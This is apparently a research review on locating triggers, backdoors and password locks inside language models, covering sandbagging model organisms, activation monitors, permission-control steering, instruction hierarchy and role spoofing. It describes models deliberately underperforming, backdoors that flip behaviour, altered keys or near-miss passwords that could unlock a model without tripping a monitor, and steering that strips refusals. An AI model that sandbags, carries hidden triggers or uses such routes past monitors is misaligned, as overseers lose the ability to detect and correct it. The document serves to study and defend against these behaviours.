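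A likely reason is that some trigger features indicate that a trigger is present but not which language it calls for. In the best layer 15 run, the same feature was the top detector for both triggers. Among the layers where the researchers could compare them, the two triggers shared strong detectors at 13 of 27 in the 8B model and at none of 10 in the 1B model. Removing such a feature could stop the switch to German, but adding it to an English prompt wouldn't indicate to later layers that the output should be German.

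The SAEs trained without triggers suggest that an auditor could find a way to influence the output language without learning which input triggers it. At layer 15, these SAEs contained features that could induce French or German, but their reconstructions destroyed most or all of the triggered behaviour, so the researchers couldn't test ablation there. At layer 26, ablation reduced triggered French from 75% to 39% and triggered German from 92% to 39%, but the best French detector had an F1 of only 0.17.

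By the last layer, few features are still specific to the trigger. The best French detector in the 8B model's final residual stream was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activity in the comparison came from them. It mostly promotes common French words. Steering with the layer's candidate features produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing them didn't reduce French output. A method that needs less compute, because it estimates the effect of ablation from gradients, ranked these features among the most important, so an auditor relying on it would have looked in the wrong place.

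### How reuse and a separate signal fit together

Lasnier and colleagues emphasise that triggers reuse the model's existing language components, while Kulumba and colleagues emphasise a signal separate from ordinary French. These findings are compatible because they mostly concern different layers. The probes do not detect the signal in layers 17 to 26, and the main shared heads for French come later, in layers 27 and 30. A signal can therefore look unlike French in the middle of the network and still feed components that produce French at the end.

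The overlap between heads is also only partial, with four to seven of the top ten trigger heads missing from the matching language list. Comparing these lists understates how much of the mechanism is specific to the trigger, because the heads that assemble the trigger in layers 3 to 7 have such small individual effects that they would seldom rank in the top ten.

It is less clear which late components matter most. For French in the 8B model, the last MLP probably matters more than the shared heads, since removing those heads had little effect. The shared heads seem to matter more for German, but Kulumba and colleagues got erratic results for that trigger and left it out. The evidence for the full sequence of assembly, hidden signal and late conversion therefore comes from one trigger in one model.

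These studies also leave open whether the trigger can be removed without side effects. Corrupting the last position stops the switch but can make the output nonsensical. Ablating a few SAE features is more selective, but Antoun and colleagues measured its effect only on triggered prompts, so the ablation might also damage the model's ordinary French without their detecting it.

### Where should a monitor read?

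In a model with an access key, ordinary compliance plays the role that ordinary French plays in Gaperon. If the key works like the Gaperon trigger, a monitor at the last layer would mainly detect that the model is about to answer, which the answer itself will soon show. A monitor at the key's own tokens in the first layer would do little more than search the prompt for the string. A better place for the monitor is the residual stream between assembly and conversion, roughly layers 8 to 30 in Gaperon-8B.

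The monitor also needs suitable training examples. A probe trained to tell refusal from compliance might miss the key's signal, as the language probes missed the trigger's signal. Comparing the real key with similar wrong keys, as Lasnier and colleagues did with their fake triggers, would target the signal more directly.

A feature that only detects the key may be enough for an alarm if users enter the key exactly. But an altered key that still works, like the Latin words in a different order, could unlock the model without activating this feature, because the feature doesn't help unlock the model. A feature whose removal locks the model again is a safer choice, because an altered key probably has to produce the same signal to have the same effect.

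The Gaperon results are least helpful for deciding which token to monitor, because the trigger comes immediately before the output, so the trigger and the prompt end at the same token. A key in a system prompt may be hundreds of tokens before the reply. Its signal could stay at the key's last token until a later attention head retrieves it, or it could spread to the tokens of the request. An easy first test would be to put a few English sentences between the Gaperon trigger and the end of the prompt, provided the switch still works at that distance.

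## How does a password lock hold back what a model can do?

A model with a password lock gives poor answers, rather than refusing, until the password appears in its prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced such models to study how safety tests may miss dangerous abilities that a model has. Researchers who lock a model know which abilities the lock hides, so they can check whether a method for uncovering hidden abilities works. The lock resembles an access key, since in both cases a string in the prompt determines how much help the model gives.

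Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned capable models to answer like a strong model when given a password and like a much weaker model otherwise. For example, a version of DeepSeek Coder 7B learned to write code as badly as Pythia 1B, a small older model, unless given the password. In their terms, a model *exhibits* an ability when it gives good answers to representative problems, and *possesses* the ability when some reasonable prompt would get it to give those answers. A prompt that supplies the ability, such as one that includes a French dictionary in a translation test, doesn't count. A locked model possesses the ability but exhibits it only with the password.

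Fine-tuning a password-locked model on a few good answers, without the password, usually restored the hidden ability. A single example was often enough for tasks with long answers, such as programming. One example can't teach a model to program, so the ability must have been there already. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information.

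Examples from one subject also restored performance in others. This happened even when each subject had its own password, though the locks were weaker in that version. The model probably had the same general tendency to answer badly across subjects, even though different passwords switched it off.

### Withholding compared with refusing

Without the password, a password-locked model gives a worse answer instead of refusing, and that answer looks like an ordinary mistake. In the firewall example, the model would write an exploit that didn't work, and the user couldn't tell whether it was able to do better. Researchers therefore can't study these locks by counting refusals, and have to compare the model's accuracy with and without the password on questions with known answers.

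Accuracy also gives a clue about whether the locked model is guessing. Guessing on questions with four options gets about 25% right. A locked model that scores close to zero must be using some of what it knows to avoid the right answer.

### Forty-eight locked models

The most detailed study of where a lock acts is *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, by Tan, Le and Williams-King. (Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, and a model organism is a model that researchers have given an unwanted behaviour in order to study it.) They put four kinds of lock on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B:

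| Lock | How the researchers installed it | When the model answers badly |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | An instruction, with no training | When the prompt tells it to give a wrong answer |
| Fine-tuned | 240 questions, each paired with the right letter after the password and a wrong letter without it | When the password is absent |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for right answers normally, and for wrong answers after a notice that the model is being evaluated | When the notice is present |
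| Circuit-broken | A fine-tuned lock, then a second round of training that changes the model's activations when the password is absent | When the password is absent |

They trained each of the last three locks five times per model with different random seeds. With one prompted lock per model, that makes 48 model organisms. The main test was 100 school science questions with four answer options each.

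The locks produced bad answers in different ways. Without the password, models with the fine-tuned lock got at most 4% of questions right, so they must have been avoiding the correct option. But 10 of the 15 reinforcement-learning locks made the model give the same letter to every question, which requires no knowledge of the answer.

### The axis between locked and honest states

The researchers recorded each layer's activations at the last token of the prompt on 40 questions, in both the locked condition and the "honest" condition, their name for the one in which the model answers as well as it can. For each layer, they subtracted the average locked activation from the average honest activation and scaled the result to length 1 to get the axis *v*. The coordinate of an activation *h* along this axis is *h*·*v*.

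They then ran the locked model and changed only this coordinate, at a single layer, to its average honest value *t*:

*h* → *h* + (*t* − *h*·*v*) *v*

Everything at right angles to *v* stays the same at that layer. Ablation is the special case in which *t* is zero. The researchers scored the result by recovery, *R*:

*R* = (edited accuracy − locked accuracy) / (honest accuracy − locked accuracy)

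If a model gets 90% right in the honest condition, 10% when locked and 82% after the edit, *R* is 72/80, or 0.9.

The axis can't separate the password's presence from the decision to answer properly, which is a weakness for research on credentials. Comparing only the two restricted prompts in the firewall example has the same problem.

### When an edit at one layer can work

According to the study, early layers detect the locked condition and write it onto the axis. A later layer reads the axis, determines the answer, and writes it into the rest of the residual stream. An edit at one layer should therefore work only if it comes after the last write to the axis and before the model starts to determine the answer.

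Take an invented model with ten layers. When the password is absent, layers 2, 3 and 4 add −1, −2 and −5 to the axis coordinate, which starts at zero. When it is present, they add +1, +2 and +5. Layer 8 reads the coordinate and writes the right answer if it is positive and a wrong one if it is negative. The researchers run the model without the password and set the coordinate to its honest value just after one layer:

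| Edit just after layer | Coordinate after the edit | Coordinate that layer 8 reads | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | −8 | Wrong |
| 2 | +1 | −6 | Wrong |
| 3 | +3 | −2 | Wrong |
| 4, 5, 6 or 7 | +8 | +8 | Right |
| 8, 9 or 10 | +8 | −8 | Wrong |

The edit works when applied after any layer from 4 to 7. If it is applied after layer 2 or 3, later layers push the coordinate back below zero. From layer 8 on, it is too late because the wrong answer is already elsewhere in the residual stream.

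Some models could have no such window. Suppose layer 6 determined part of the answer, layer 7 wrote to the axis again, and layer 8 determined the rest. An edit after layer 5 would correct only the first part and an edit after layer 7 only the second, so the researchers would need both. If each layer wrote to the axis and determined some of the answer in the same step, even several edits might fail.

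### Where the locks turned out to be

The researchers chose one layer for each model on 20 separate questions, then counted the lock as recovered if *R* on the test questions was at least 0.7. Leaving out the circuit-broken locks, they recovered 28 of 33, with a median *R* of 0.96. The table gives the number recovered and the median for each group:

| Lock | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
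|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 1 of 1 (0.90) | 1 of 1 (0.92) | 1 of 1 (0.85) |
| Fine-tuned | 4 of 5 (0.92) | 5 of 5 (1.00) | 3 of 5 (0.85) |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 of 5 (0.93) | 5 of 5 (0.99) | 4 of 5 (0.96) |
| Circuit-broken | 0 of 5 (0.01) | 0 of 5 (0.05) | 0 of 5 (0.05) |

The number of layers at which the edit worked varied widely, even between locks that differed only in their random seed. For Qwen's five fine-tuned locks, it was 13, 17, 2, 3 and 0.

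The five failures weren't all alike. In one Qwen model, writes to the axis continued past the layer where the answer began to form. Editing the best single layer gave an *R* of 0.44, while editing every layer in the tested range gave 0.95. In one Mistral model, the writes and the answer both built up gradually over about 15 layers, and even editing every layer in the range gave an *R* of only 0.16. But in 11 of the 33 models, editing every layer in the range recovered less than editing only the selected layer.

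Correcting one coordinate failed to open the circuit-broken locks at any layer, as the window rule predicts. Their second round of training covered the layers from 30% to 80% of the network's depth. When the password was absent, it pushed the activations at each of these layers away from their original values in many dimensions at once. Correcting one coordinate leaves the rest of that change in place, and the next layer in this range adds to it.

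The evidence is stronger for the start of the window than for its end. The layer with the largest write to the axis predicted well where the edit worked best (a correlation of 0.84), and in the median model the best layer came one layer later. The researchers estimated where the answer is fixed by finding the layer at which activations for the same answer letter suddenly cluster together. In 13 of the 28 recovered models, the edit still worked two or more layers after that point. In three Mistral models, it worked only 11 or more layers after it. Either this estimate often misses the relevant layer or the model can still change its answer afterwards.

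When an edit along this axis fails, a different edit at a single layer may still work. In a follow-up, *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) found that editing along a direction almost at right angles to the axis restored most of the correct answers in two fine-tuned locks where the axis had failed at every layer. The axis is therefore not the only direction that can affect a lock, much as several directions can control refusal.

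### A threshold, and a different axis for each kind of lock

A companion study, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), tested 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Setting the coordinate to its honest value at a few selected layers recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy.

They also tried setting the coordinate to different values. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the coordinate was −28 in the locked state and +68 in the unlocked state. Accuracy stayed low as they raised the coordinate from −28, then rose steeply at roughly +30, about 61% of the way to the unlocked value. Zero is only 29% of the way, which helps explain why setting the coordinate to zero recovered just 26% of the lost accuracy. In a model like this, ablation alone would make the axis look much less important than it is.

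The axis seems to depend more on how the researchers installed the lock than on what it hides. An axis that Le and colleagues measured on school science questions also restored withheld answers on a test of hazardous knowledge. But the axes for prompted and fine-tuned locks were nearly at right angles, and neither worked on the other kind of lock. An auditor therefore couldn't measure one "withholding" axis and expect to find it in every model. For an access key, too, the auditor may have to measure the axis on the particular model and lock.

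### Replaying the password through attention

The circuit-broken locks led to a second test, which works through attention instead of changing the residual stream directly. In each attention head, every token has a key and a value. Later tokens use the key to decide how much attention to pay to it, and the value is the information they copy. (This kind of key has nothing to do with access keys.)

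The researchers ran each password-locked model on the password, saved the keys and values at its tokens, and supplied them at every layer while the model read a question without the password. Recovery was complete (*R* = 1.00) for both the fine-tuned and the circuit-broken locks, on all three base models.

This had to happen, because a transformer's later tokens receive information about the password only through those keys and values. The researchers prove that, apart from rounding errors, replaying them is the same calculation as putting the password in the prompt. The result therefore confirms that the information travels through the keys and values, but it doesn't show which heads matter, because every head at every layer received the saved values. Replaying them to only some heads or layers would locate the effect more precisely.

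It does help explain why the two tests differ on circuit-broken locks. Editing the axis is meant to undo the lock's effect after it has begun, whereas the replay supplies the password information before the training-induced changes to the model's activations start. The lock can be spread over half the network and still depend on information from a few tokens.

The model did not require an exact match to the password, which was a capitalised word and four digits between vertical bars. A password with different digits worked as well as the real one, and so did one with both a different word and different digits. Removing the bars reduced recovery to between 0.6 and 0.7. When the researchers replayed only the first few tokens of the password, recovery increased with the number of tokens.

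By the same proof, replaying a wrong password is equivalent to typing it, so this tests near-miss passwords, which SudoLM's evaluation did not. The models seem to have learned only the password's general format. It is less clear how much a prefix can differ from that format and still unlock them, and a prefix of ordinary words would be a useful comparison.

A monitor that searched the prompt for the exact password would miss the wrong passwords that also unlocked the model. A monitor that measured the axis coordinate could catch them if they all move it past the same threshold. Measuring the coordinate under each wrong password would test whether they do.

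### What happens among the attention heads?

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, studied how attention heads vary together. They recorded each head's output at the end of the prompt on 400 questions. For every pair of heads *i* and *j*, they found the combinations of outputs that correlated most strongly and merged the correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on into one score:

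*S*(*i*, *j*) = −½ [log(1 − ρ₁²) + log(1 − ρ₂²) + …]

The researchers linked the top quarter of pairs of heads to form a network. They sorted the heads into communities, groups that tend to vary together, using separate questions that the model answered honestly. They then compared how many links each head had within its community when the prompt asked for right answers and when it asked for wrong ones.

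Prompting four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters to sandbag reduced the links between attention heads in the same community. This happened in every model with each of four methods for finding communities. With one method, for example, the average head in Mistral-24B had links within its community to 7.0% of all the model's other heads under the honest prompt and 5.9% when sandbagging. Rewording the honest prompt had a much smaller effect.

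As a further control, the researchers compared withholding an answer (sandbagging) with refusing to give one. In the two models they tested, telling the model never to answer the question reduced the links by 0.02 to 0.18 percentage points, compared with 0.31 to 1.66 for sandbagging. The two instructions evidently affect the heads differently. However, the control tested a blanket order to refuse, not a model that refuses because a credential is missing.

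Removing the heads that lost the most links raised accuracy under the sandbagging prompt from 24% to 53% in Mistral-24B and from 27% to 65% in Qwen3-32B, while removing random heads made little difference. Accuracy under the honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 points in any of the four models. This is good evidence that the selected heads help to suppress answers when a prompt asks for it, although Niyigaba and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between the network pattern itself and sandbagging.

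The same approach did much less for locks in the weights. On two password-locked and two circuit-broken Mistral models, the researchers compared prompting methods with and without head removal:

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's reply for it | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
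| The same, with selected heads removed | 57.6% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.7% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| The same, with selected heads removed | 58.4% | 52.7% | 27.0% | 28.1% |

Removing the heads added at most about 1.4 points. Training a small adjustment to the selected heads had a larger effect and brought both password-locked models to about 52%. But this training also requires correct answers, so the gain doesn't show that those heads originally held the lock.

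The choice of heads may be part of the problem. To avoid using the password, the researchers compared the locked model's normal run with a run where they wrote the start of its reply. The heads that differ between those runs may be responding to the partial reply and have little to do with detecting a password. It would be more direct to compare the password with fake ones that don't unlock the model, as Lasnier and colleagues did for language triggers.

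Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) also report in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* that locked and unlocked activations differ in overall geometric shape, but this difference doesn't show where the lock is either.

### How much depends on training?

Training can determine whether a lock is separable, meaning that researchers can open it by changing one coordinate. The fine-tuned and circuit-broken locks used the same password and questions, and models with either kind gave good answers with the password and bad ones without it. But changing one coordinate opened most of the fine-tuned locks and none of the circuit-broken ones. Results also varied between random seeds, even with the same training recipe.

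How a model is locked also affects how easily the ability returns. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026, *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*) trained a model to report easy software flaws but withhold ones that a weaker model would probably miss. They also trained it to keep withholding those flaws despite persistent questions and further fine-tuning. The model resisted both better than an ordinary password-locked model, although its hidden reasoning often still identified the flaw. A monitor that reads this reasoning might find the withheld answer without locating any lock in the activations.

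Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 models of about a billion parameters to have harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military contexts. They matched models with the same habit on how strongly they showed it, but how well interpretability methods worked still varied widely with the training method. A developer who wants to monitor a credential could therefore compare several ways of training it into the model and keep the one whose internal signal is easiest to read.

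Multiple-choice science questions are a narrow test of these findings. The model fixes its whole answer as one letter at the end of the prompt, so the lock could plausibly act within a single window of layers. In a long reply, the model makes new choices at every token and could withhold something halfway through. Even on a second set of science questions, using the same axes and layers, the number of recovered locks fell from 28 to 25 of 33 and the median *R* from 0.96 to 0.82. Le and colleagues restored locked programming ability in three models specialised for code, but their method was fragile in a general-purpose one. The 48 locks produce wrong answers instead of refusals, so they don't show whether a key that controls refusal would also act through one axis.

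## Do models represent who is asking, and does that change whether they refuse?

A password such as "harbor-42-quill" has no special effect on a model until fine-tuning gives it one. A credential can also be a statement in ordinary language, such as "the user is a licensed pharmacist" or "this user may see payroll records". Models learn about pharmacists and payrolls during pretraining, so such a statement may change a model's activations and answers without further training. Researchers have found such changes for permission levels, for the apparent character of the user, and for the character the model adopts. It is less clear whether any of these changes shows that the model represents authorisation.

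### Five departments, five regions

In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B the same workplace questions under five permission classes: human resources, finance, legal, sales, and research and development. The activations at the last token clustered by permission class, most clearly in layers 11 to 13 of Llama, 16 to 18 of Gemma and 19 to 21 of Qwen.

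The researchers scored each layer by adding two numbers. One is the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the department on held-out examples. The other is the silhouette score, which compares a point's distance *a* from its own cluster with its distance *b* from the others:

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The silhouette score is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. Zhang and colleagues describe the clusters as distinguishable but not strictly linearly separable.

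To control what the model reveals, they average the activations for each department to get an anchor, *c*ₚ for permission *p*. When a user asks a question, the software measures how far the activation *h* is from the anchor for that user's permission. If it is close, the model answers normally, and if it is very far away, the model refuses. In between, the software moves the activation towards the permitted anchor and away from the others:

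*h* → *h* + α(*c*ₚ − *h*) − β Σ(*c*ⱼ − *h*)

The sum covers the departments the user cannot access. With the paper's settings (α = 0.6, β = 0.02) and four such departments, the new activation is 0.48*h* + 0.6*c*ₚ − 0.02Σ*c*ⱼ, so a little under half of the original activation remains.

The largest gain was on prompts in which the user pretended to have another role. The table gives the share that got past the restrictions:

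| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 28% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92% | 28% | 10% |
| Gemma 7B | 89% | 31% | 8% |

In the main test, the rate of restricted terms in the answers was already low with a policy in the prompt (1.8% to 3.3%), and anchors reduced it to between 0.5% and 0.9%.

The permission regions themselves may contribute little to this. Setting α to zero, which removes the pull towards the permitted anchor, left the rate of restricted terms at 1.3%, the same as at the default setting. The score for satisfying permitted requests fell only from 0.905 to 0.880. The refusal threshold and the small push away from other departments may explain much of the effect.

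### Permission as a shift in a few directions

An overlapping team studied finer permissions in a medical records system. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with four roles: medical practitioners, accountants, logistics administrators and human resources managers. Each role had four permission levels, which determined how many sensitive fields the user could see. The researchers measured the effect of a permission as a difference at the last token:

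Δ*h* = *h*(question with a permission prompt) − *h*(question without one)

In two-dimensional maps, activations for different roles formed separate clusters. Related permissions shifted the activations in similar directions, and stronger permissions shifted them further. The shifts lay mostly in a small part of the activation space. In Qwen, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation, and 162 accounted for 95%. In Llama, 17 of 4,096 dimensions accounted for 80%, and 220 accounted for 95%.

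PERMIT uses this pattern to control answers. It projects the layer 20 activation onto 32 directions, applies an adjustment specific to the user's permission, and adds the resulting change back to the residual stream. Without permission rules, Llama and Qwen both leaked restricted information in about 97% of test cases. Rules in the system prompt reduced leakage to 9.0% in Llama and 42.2% in Qwen, while the better of two versions of PERMIT reduced it to 0% in Llama and 2.5% in Qwen. When prompts included instructions to ignore the rules or pretend the user had higher privileges, Llama's leakage was 14.0% with rules in the system prompt and 1.0% with PERMIT.

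So editing activations can enforce a detailed policy. But Sun and colleagues trained the 32 directions and the adjustments on correct answers for each permission, so the directions may not be the ones through which a permission statement normally affects the model.

### Could it just be the words?

Neither study rules out that the activations differ simply because the prompts contain different words, a problem that also applies to probes for a secret key. In PERMIT, each permission has its own system prompt, and the comparison has no permission prompt. Twenty system prompts about the weather in twenty cities would probably form separate clusters too.

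The small number of dimensions is also weak evidence. Sun and colleagues divided the permissions into 20 conditions. If each condition's prompt added its own fixed vector to the activations, the shifts would span at most 20 dimensions, whatever the prompts were about. They also found that stronger permissions cause larger shifts, which is harder to explain this way, although prompts for stronger permissions may also mention more fields.

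A better test would cross the user's department with the policy, so that the same words appear in authorised and unauthorised prompts:

| Policy in the prompt | User works in finance | User works in legal |
|---|---|---|
| Finance may see salaries, legal may not | Authorised | Not authorised |
| Legal may see salaries, finance may not | Not authorised | Authorised |

Neither the department nor the policy alone predicts authorisation. A linear probe that identified authorised prompts, even for departments and wordings left out of its training, would have to be detecting the result of combining the two.

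Researchers can also compare a probe with a classifier given only a description of the prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) did this for conflicts between the system prompt and the user, such as one asking for JSON and the other for plain prose. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on the activations predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes). A classifier given only which instructions conflicted, how they were phrased and which side gave which reached 80%. The activations therefore added 17 points, much less than the probe's 47-point lead over guessing.

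### What the model infers about the user

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) give early evidence in *Who's asking?* that a model's representation of the user affects whether it refuses. They tested Llama 2 13B chat on 100 requests, most of them harmful but worded to sound less so. The model started to answer, or said it was willing to, 39% of the time.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues changed the apparent user in two ways, one of which was to put about 100 statements of identity, such as "I am motivated by the pursuit of knowledge", before each request. Most descriptions of an antisocial user made the model answer less often. Of four favourable descriptions, only that of a curious user made it answer significantly more often. The statements also tended to make the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers suggest that the model treats a user's claim to be good as suspicious.

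Second, they steered the model with directions for the same traits. This had larger effects, mainly on the harmful requests. Subtracting the direction for a selfish user at layer 13 of 40 raised the answer rate to 52%, while subtracting a refusal direction raised it to 42%. Steering the model toward representing the user as trustworthy can therefore make it more likely to answer than a user's written claim to be trustworthy.

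Professional claims can also increase refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), a study of criminal-law material, reports that prefixes invoking a lawyer or a supreme court significantly increased refusals in Llama, Gemma and Apertus models. Qwen 3, which almost never refused, showed no significant change. If a model hasn't been trained to accept a role statement as a credential, the statement may act as a warning sign.

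To see how the apparent user changes refusal, Ghandeharioun and colleagues copied activations from a steered run into a second prompt that asked the model to explain the motives behind the request. When the selfish direction had been subtracted, the model gave more charitable explanations, such as attributing a request for misinformation to an interest in a "fictional study". This suggests that the user's apparent identity can affect recognition, the first of the three places where a credential could take effect, by making the same request seem less harmful.

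The geometry suggests a more direct connection but is harder to interpret. At layer 13, the directions for a selfish user and for refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.88. However, the researchers built both directions from yes-or-no questions, and they found that this format makes directions more similar regardless of their meaning.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also conclude that safeguards act in later layers. When the model produced its first word, they passed activations from earlier layers directly to the final layer. The share of requests answered rose from 39% to 55% when they counted a request as answered if any layer after 13 yielded an answer. The best single layer reached only 40%, so nearly all of the increase comes from trying many layers. This fits their view that different layers stop different requests, but some of the increase could be chance variation between attempts.

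### The model's own persona

A system prompt can describe the user ("The user is a pharmacist"), the model ("You are an expert who answers every question in full"), or both. A description of the model can change whether it refuses without implying anything about who is asking. A credential that unlocks answers might therefore work by changing the model's persona without changing its representation of the user.

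Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, built a direction for a compliant persona in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They compared activations under system prompts that told the model to answer fully with activations under prompts that told it to withhold information. They added this direction at layer 20 while the models responded to 313 harmful requests, and then tried to restore refusal:

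| Change to the model | Refusals, Llama | Refusals, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Same, with persona direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Same, with persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
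| Same, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts late, by changing whether the model expresses a refusal it has already computed. The table supports this less than it seems to, because the persona direction is added at layer 20. Removing it at layer 18 has no effect because it hasn't been added yet, and removing it at layer 20 just cancels the addition. The failure of the refusal direction at layer 14 is more informative, but it may only show that a strong change at layer 20 can override an earlier one. A fairer test would set the persona through the system prompt, so it could influence every layer, and then remove its direction at one layer at a time.

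Llama also complied less often than the fall in its refusals suggests. Of the steered replies, 42% counted as harmful compliance, while 56% were neither refusals nor harmful and were typically incoherent or off topic. The persona direction is only weakly opposed to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it is not simply the refusal direction reversed. But the prompts used to derive it contrast answering with withholding, so it may represent willingness to answer more than identity.

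### How models rank system, user and tool text

Developers train models to prioritize instructions by their source, a ranking known as the instruction hierarchy. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the order, from highest to lowest, as system prompt, user, conversation history and tool output. The chat format puts special markers around each message to identify its source. Under this ranking, a permission statement in the system prompt should outrank a conflicting claim in the user's message, and text on a web page fetched by a tool should not grant permissions at all.

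Models vary in how often they follow this ranking. In the eight models that Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested, the system prompt won between 10% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 96% of conflicts. On a smaller set of conflicts, steering Llama with the average of four probes' directions raised the system prompt's share from 13% to 53%. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 16%, so the best detector again gave little control. All of these conflicts concerned format and style, and the results may differ for permissions.

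A system prompt differs from a user message in both position and role. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these effects in 14 open models by sending the same instructions in different places. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. When each had its own message, they followed the first 23% to 63% of the time. Qwen 3 models mostly followed the later message, while gpt-oss models favoured the developer message, their equivalent of the system prompt.

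The system role sometimes made an instruction weaker. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, an operator's policy at the start of the conversation took precedence less often as a system message than as a labelled user message with the same text. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every model. Moving a role statement to another message could therefore change its effect even if the wording stayed the same.

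The distance between an instruction and a later request also matters. Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma 4 31B to respond only in English, then later asked it to rewrite an answer in French. The model kept to English 62% of the time after one unrelated exchange, and never after eight. Yet it was almost always right when asked whether the request conflicted with an earlier instruction. In a long conversation, a probe could therefore still detect an early restriction that no longer affects the model's answers.

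Internal measurements suggest one reason for these failures. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in different role markers, so the probes couldn't learn from the wording. The permission studies lack this kind of control. The researchers then put user-style text inside tool-output markers. Across four models, the probes still gave it a 76% to 88% probability of being user text. Plain statements about who had written a passage also shifted the readings. For system text, the readings declined with distance from the start of the prompt, and inserting system markers made no difference.

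### Belief without verification

A language model receives only text, so the sentence "the user is a licensed pharmacist" becomes the same tokens whether the operator has checked a licence or the user has made up the claim. An internal "authorised" state therefore leads the model to behave as if the user were authorised, but it can't record whether anyone has verified the claim.

A secret key provides some evidence of authority because outsiders shouldn't know it. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the key is kept secret and how strictly the model has learned to check it. Anyone can write a role statement, so it is evidence only if it appears where only the operator's software can write and the model reliably distinguishes that place from others.

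Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a model could identify the source of a message exactly by finding the most recent genuine message marker and reading the role next to it, since ordinary text can't contain those markers. A two-layer transformer could carry out this rule. But in normal training data, the style and layout of a message predict its source almost as well, so, as with access keys, training doesn't particularly favour the exact rule. They found that current models, including commercial ones, make mistakes when style or layout is misleading.

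The software that runs the model records where each message came from. Edelman and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the role that the model's activations assign to each token, then compared the readings with the software's record. They flagged mismatches, such as tool output that the activations represented as user text. The probe separated successful impersonations from clean conversations almost perfectly, even though it was trained only on conversations filled with random tokens. Asking the model who had written a passage worked less well, because the passage could include instructions to give a false answer.

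For permissions, the corresponding record would be the account database. The alarm would sound when the model's activations resembled those for an authorised user but the account lacked the permission. This would require an authorisation probe that had passed the test that crosses departments with policies.

Both permission-control methods already rely on outside records. Zhang and colleagues assume that the login system is secure, and their software chooses the anchor from the user's assigned permission. Someone who pretends to work in another department changes the prompt but not the anchor, which may help explain why fewer impersonations succeeded. PERMIT also receives the permission from outside. If someone logged in with a stolen account, either method would steer the model towards that account's permissions, and the same prompt would produce the same activations as it would for the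 rightful owner.

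## Is the trigger mechanism separate from the refusal mechanism?

Two 2026 studies of backdoors seem to give opposite answers, but they can both be right because one looked for separate components and the other for separate directions. The first stopped a backdoor by switching off fewer than one in 200 of a model's neurons, with little damage to its other abilities. The second removed a backdoor and found that the model then answered more harmful requests. Both studies' main results come from backdoors that make a model refuse or insult the user, whereas a credential lets a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

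### Two small circuits

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) looked for the components behind backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They gave every neuron an on-off switch and used gradient descent to find the best settings. Because an on-off switch has no gradient, they treated each one as continuous when calculating how to adjust it.

The search simultaneously produces a "clean" network, which should behave normally even when the trigger is present, and a "backdoor circuit", which should produce the backdoor's output by itself. Penalties keep the clean network large, the backdoor circuit small and the overlap between them low.

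The best-performing example is a refusal backdoor, in which a three-word phrase makes Llama refuse any request. Switching off 0.42% of the neurons cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0% on familiar prompts and to 0.4% on prompts from another dataset. Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell only from 68.8 to 67.2.

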